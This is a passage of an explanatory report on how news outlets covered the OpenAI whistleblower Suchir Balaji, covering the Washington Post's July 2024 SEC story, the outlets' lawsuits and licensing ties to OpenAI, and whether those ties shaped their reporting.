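Balaji's parents have also campaigned on whistleblower law. Ramarao hoped her son's death would lead to better protection for people who speak out about AI, according to Schweller (2025), in *San Fransisco Police Rule OpenAI Whistleblower Death a Suicide in Final Report*. By May 2026 the parents were planning to meet policymakers in Washington and wanted protection for court witnesses too. Neither Schweller nor Wang connects the case to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 to shield AI workers from retaliation for reporting dangers or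 violations of the law. Balaji had already resigned when he made his criticism public, so protection against being sacked or demoted would have come too late for him.

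## How The Washington Post covered the case

Searches for Washington Post articles about Balaji from his October 2024 interview to December 2026 found none. This is weak evidence that the paper didn't cover him, because the same searches missed the Post's own page for a July 2024 story on OpenAI that it certainly published. The Post may have reported his death itself, run a wire story or printed nothing.

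The July story shows how the Post was covering OpenAI's insiders shortly before Balaji became one of the company's public critics.

### The July 2024 story on OpenAI's contracts

On 13 July 2024, the month before Balaji left OpenAI, The Washington Post (2024) reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The reporters were Pranshu Verma, Cat Zakrzewski and Nitasha Tiku, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI NDAs barred staff from airing safety risks say whistleblowers* (2024). The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had given the Post a seven-page letter in which the whistleblowers described their complaint and urged the SEC to act on it.

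The whistleblowers objected to OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements and to related clauses in its employment and severance contracts. The SEC can pay people whose information leads to a successful case, and the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI made staff give up their right to these payments and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses, which barred staff from criticising the company, made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, told the Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported wrongdoing to the government.

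The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and require the company to tell past and present employees that they were free to report violations. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

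The Post was the first to report the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, but Vox had already published the restrictive agreements in May, as Whistleblower Network News pointed out. The Associated Press then obtained a copy of the letter from Grassley's office and credited the Post with reporting it first. ABC News carried the AP story as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. A day before the SEC story, the Post had reported that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Grassley cited both Post stories in a letter to the company, and five senators separately questioned Sam Altman about the agreements.

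The whistleblowers complained anonymously to the SEC about contracts that might stop employees from speaking, whereas Balaji spoke to a newspaper under his own name about copyright. The SEC has no authority over copyright, which owners mostly enforce by suing. Balaji worked at OpenAI when the whistleblowers filed their complaint in June 2024, but there is no evidence that he was one of them. If OpenAI had really dropped its nondisparagement terms by July, he was freer to criticise the company than colleagues who had left earlier.

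Grassley later sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with Senator Amy Klobuchar and others. By April 2026, the bill had been stuck in committee for nearly a year, according to *The Death of an AI Whistleblower*, a feature in The Nation (Silverman, 2026).

### What other outlets reported

Coverage of Balaji by five other outlets is easier to trace. The table lists each outlet's own reporting and any legal or commercial tie the outlet had to OpenAI at the time.

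| Outlet | First-hand reporting | Tie to OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | Whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, July 2024; no article on Balaji found | None established in July 2024; content partnership from April 2025 |
| The New York Times | Interviews with Balaji, October 2024 | Suing OpenAI |
| The Mercury News | His death, confirmed with officials, December 2024 | Suing OpenAI |
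| Associated Press | Late-October interview with Balaji, used in its December 2024 report of his death | Licensing and technology agreement |
| Fortune | Interviews with family and friends, February 2025 | None established |
| The Nation | Interviews with whistleblowing specialists and brief contact with his parents, April 2026 | None established |

The outlets differed most over how much Balaji mattered to the lawsuits. O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that it was unclear how much of what Balaji had revealed courts would admit as evidence. The Mercury News wrote that information he held "was expected to play a key part in lawsuits". Silverman called Balaji's story "a key element" in the Times's case. Both descriptions went beyond the filing, which only listed him as a proposed custodian.

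The outlets also differed over his death, partly because they wrote at different times. In December 2024, the Mercury News and the Associated Press had little information beyond the authorities' first statements. Fortune's initial report, *OpenAI whistleblower found dead in San Francisco apartment* (Ma, 2024), drew on CNBC and The New York Times. Two months later, the magazine did its own interviews for Garfinkle and Schwartz's article about the family's search for answers. By September 2025, after the official findings had been published, Lichtenberg and Roytburg were calling them "overwhelming" and the murder claim a baseless conspiracy theory.

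Silverman was more equivocal in April 2026, calling the overall picture "mixed". He acknowledged the bolted door but also wrote of "the absence of an authoritative investigation", more than a year after the police and the medical examiner had published their findings. They had investigated and reached a conclusion, though a reader may reasonably think their investigation inadequate.

Silverman also contacted Balaji's parents. Ramarao declined an interview and later emailed that they would not talk to him unless someone they trusted introduced him. Ramamurthy spoke briefly by phone, then hung up. Silverman reports that the couple had gone through about half a dozen lawyers, dropped their lawsuit against the police, and backed a ballot measure opposing OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

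### Lawsuits, licensing deals and ownership

At least two of the outlets disclosed their ties to OpenAI. The Mercury News said in its first report of Balaji's death that it was among the newspapers suing OpenAI. A syndicated copy, The Star's *OpenAI whistleblower found dead in San Francisco apartment* (2024), also mentions the paper's suit against Microsoft. The Associated Press noted at the end of its report that it had a licensing and technology agreement giving OpenAI access to part of its text archives.

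The New York Times' *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law* drew comment about the paper's interests almost immediately. eDiscovery Today asked, "So, guess who decided to tell his story?" in a 2024 article with the same title, noting that the Times was suing OpenAI for billions of dollars.

The Post later partnered with OpenAI in a deal announced on 22 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Under the deal, ChatGPT shows summaries and quotations from Post articles, with links to the originals, when users ask relevant questions. OpenAI said it had similar partnerships with more than 20 news publishers. The announcement did not include a price.

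In his legal argument, Balaji had cited licensing deals as evidence of a market for training data, but the Post's announcement of its own deal mentions only the display of its articles in ChatGPT's answers. Digiday noticed the same shift away from training in other agreements. Axel Springer's deal in December 2023 and Time's in June 2024 explicitly included training, while The Guardian's in February 2025 used wording similar to the Post's. Unless the Post's contract contains unannounced terms about training, it is better evidence that publishers can charge for the use of their journalism in answers than for its use in training.

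Jeff Bezos's ownership of the Post is another possible conflict of interest because he founded Amazon, which has large AI interests. Engadget's *The Washington Post partners with OpenAI to bring its content to ChatGPT* described the partnership as unsurprising given Amazon's AI investments and Bezos's announcement in February 2025 that the Post's opinion section would defend personal liberties and free markets. That change concerned opinion pieces, so it is not evidence that he influenced news reporting on OpenAI. Any stake Amazon took in OpenAI would give Bezos a more direct interest in OpenAI's success, but it could not explain coverage from before the investment.

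### Whether these ties shaped the coverage

There is a reasonable case for suspicion. As plaintiffs, The New York Times and The Mercury News stood to gain if the public believed OpenAI had broken the law. The Mercury News also overstated Balaji's importance to the lawsuits, which happened to favour the plaintiffs. A publisher with an OpenAI contract has the opposite incentive, since it may want the company to renew.

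In January 2025, jjmilt, a former newspaper police reporter, complained in *Why Hasn't the New York Times Reported Suchir Balaji's Death?* that the paper had apparently not covered the death, even though it had interviewed Balaji at length. He had searched online for a story on 16 January and again two days later, and found none. He argued that reporters fight to cover such a death, so someone must have told them not to. He thought the paper's lawsuit was the likely reason and wondered whether the Times feared litigation or a conflict of interest, but admitted that he did not know.

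If the Times had still published nothing nearly two months after Balaji died, that was surprising. But online searches can miss articles, as the searches for Post coverage did, and jjmilt had no evidence that an editor had stopped a story.

The explanation from jjmilt, that the lawsuit gave the Times a reason to ignore Balaji's death, also conflicts with eDiscovery Today's suspicion in October that it gave the paper a reason to publicise him. Either could be true, since lawyers may welcome an interview with a critic of OpenAI and still worry about a story on the death of someone they have just named in court. But if the lawsuit can explain both publicising Balaji and ignoring his death, neither is much evidence that it influenced the newsroom.

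The wider pattern does not fit the theory well either. The Associated Press published Balaji's view that OpenAI's practices were illegal, even though it had an agreement with the company. The Mercury News was suing OpenAI, but in January 2025 it ran an article that was sceptical of the murder allegation. Its headline, reproduced in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Whistleblower’s Death Fuels ‘Conspiracy Theory’ Boosted by Elon Musk*, put "conspiracy theory" in quotation marks. A newspaper that only wanted to damage OpenAI would have had little reason to publish that article. Fortune and The Nation had no established ties to OpenAI, yet they reached different judgments about the death. Silverman exaggerated Balaji's role in the lawsuit at least as much as The Mercury News did, so such exaggeration does not require a financial motive.

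The Post announced its partnership with OpenAI six months after Balaji's interview and about two months after the city published its findings. Negotiations may have begun earlier, but the announced deal could only have affected coverage of later events, such as Altman's interview with Tucker Carlson or the parents' campaign in 2026. In July 2024, the Post had published two damaging stories about OpenAI. They are evidence against the idea that it had always avoided criticising the company, though they do not rule out later influence.

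Ordinary editorial decisions could also explain thin coverage. Many newsrooms are cautious about reporting suicides, especially when the person was not widely known. The authorities released little new information between their first statements in December and the full findings in February, so a newspaper without sources close to the family had little to add. It could also run the Associated Press report, as The Independent did, instead of assigning its own reporter. At The New York Times, editors may have been wary of writing about a man whom the paper's lawyers wanted as a source of evidence. Such caution would be an effect of the lawsuit, but not the same as suppressing a story to protect the paper's legal position.

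Politics may also have affected the coverage. Silverman argues that Democratic politicians lost interest after the police closed the case, while right-wing podcasters and Musk kept promoting the claim that Balaji was murdered. He thinks liberals came to dismiss the story as right-wing misinformation. Editors may have done the same, although he offers no direct evidence about their decisions.

To show that a commercial or legal tie influenced the coverage, a researcher would first need each paper's complete archive, including wire stories and corrections, to establish what it published and when. The most direct evidence would be an internal message from an executive or lawyer discouraging a story, a finished draft that editors dropped without a journalistic reason, or testimony from the reporters involved. A contract that gave OpenAI some say over coverage would also be significant.

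Without such evidence, a researcher could compare the Post's coverage of similar OpenAI controversies before and after their partnership began in April 2025, and check whether coverage by publishers without a deal changed in the same way. Balaji's case alone offers too little material for that comparison because most of the main events took place before the partnership.
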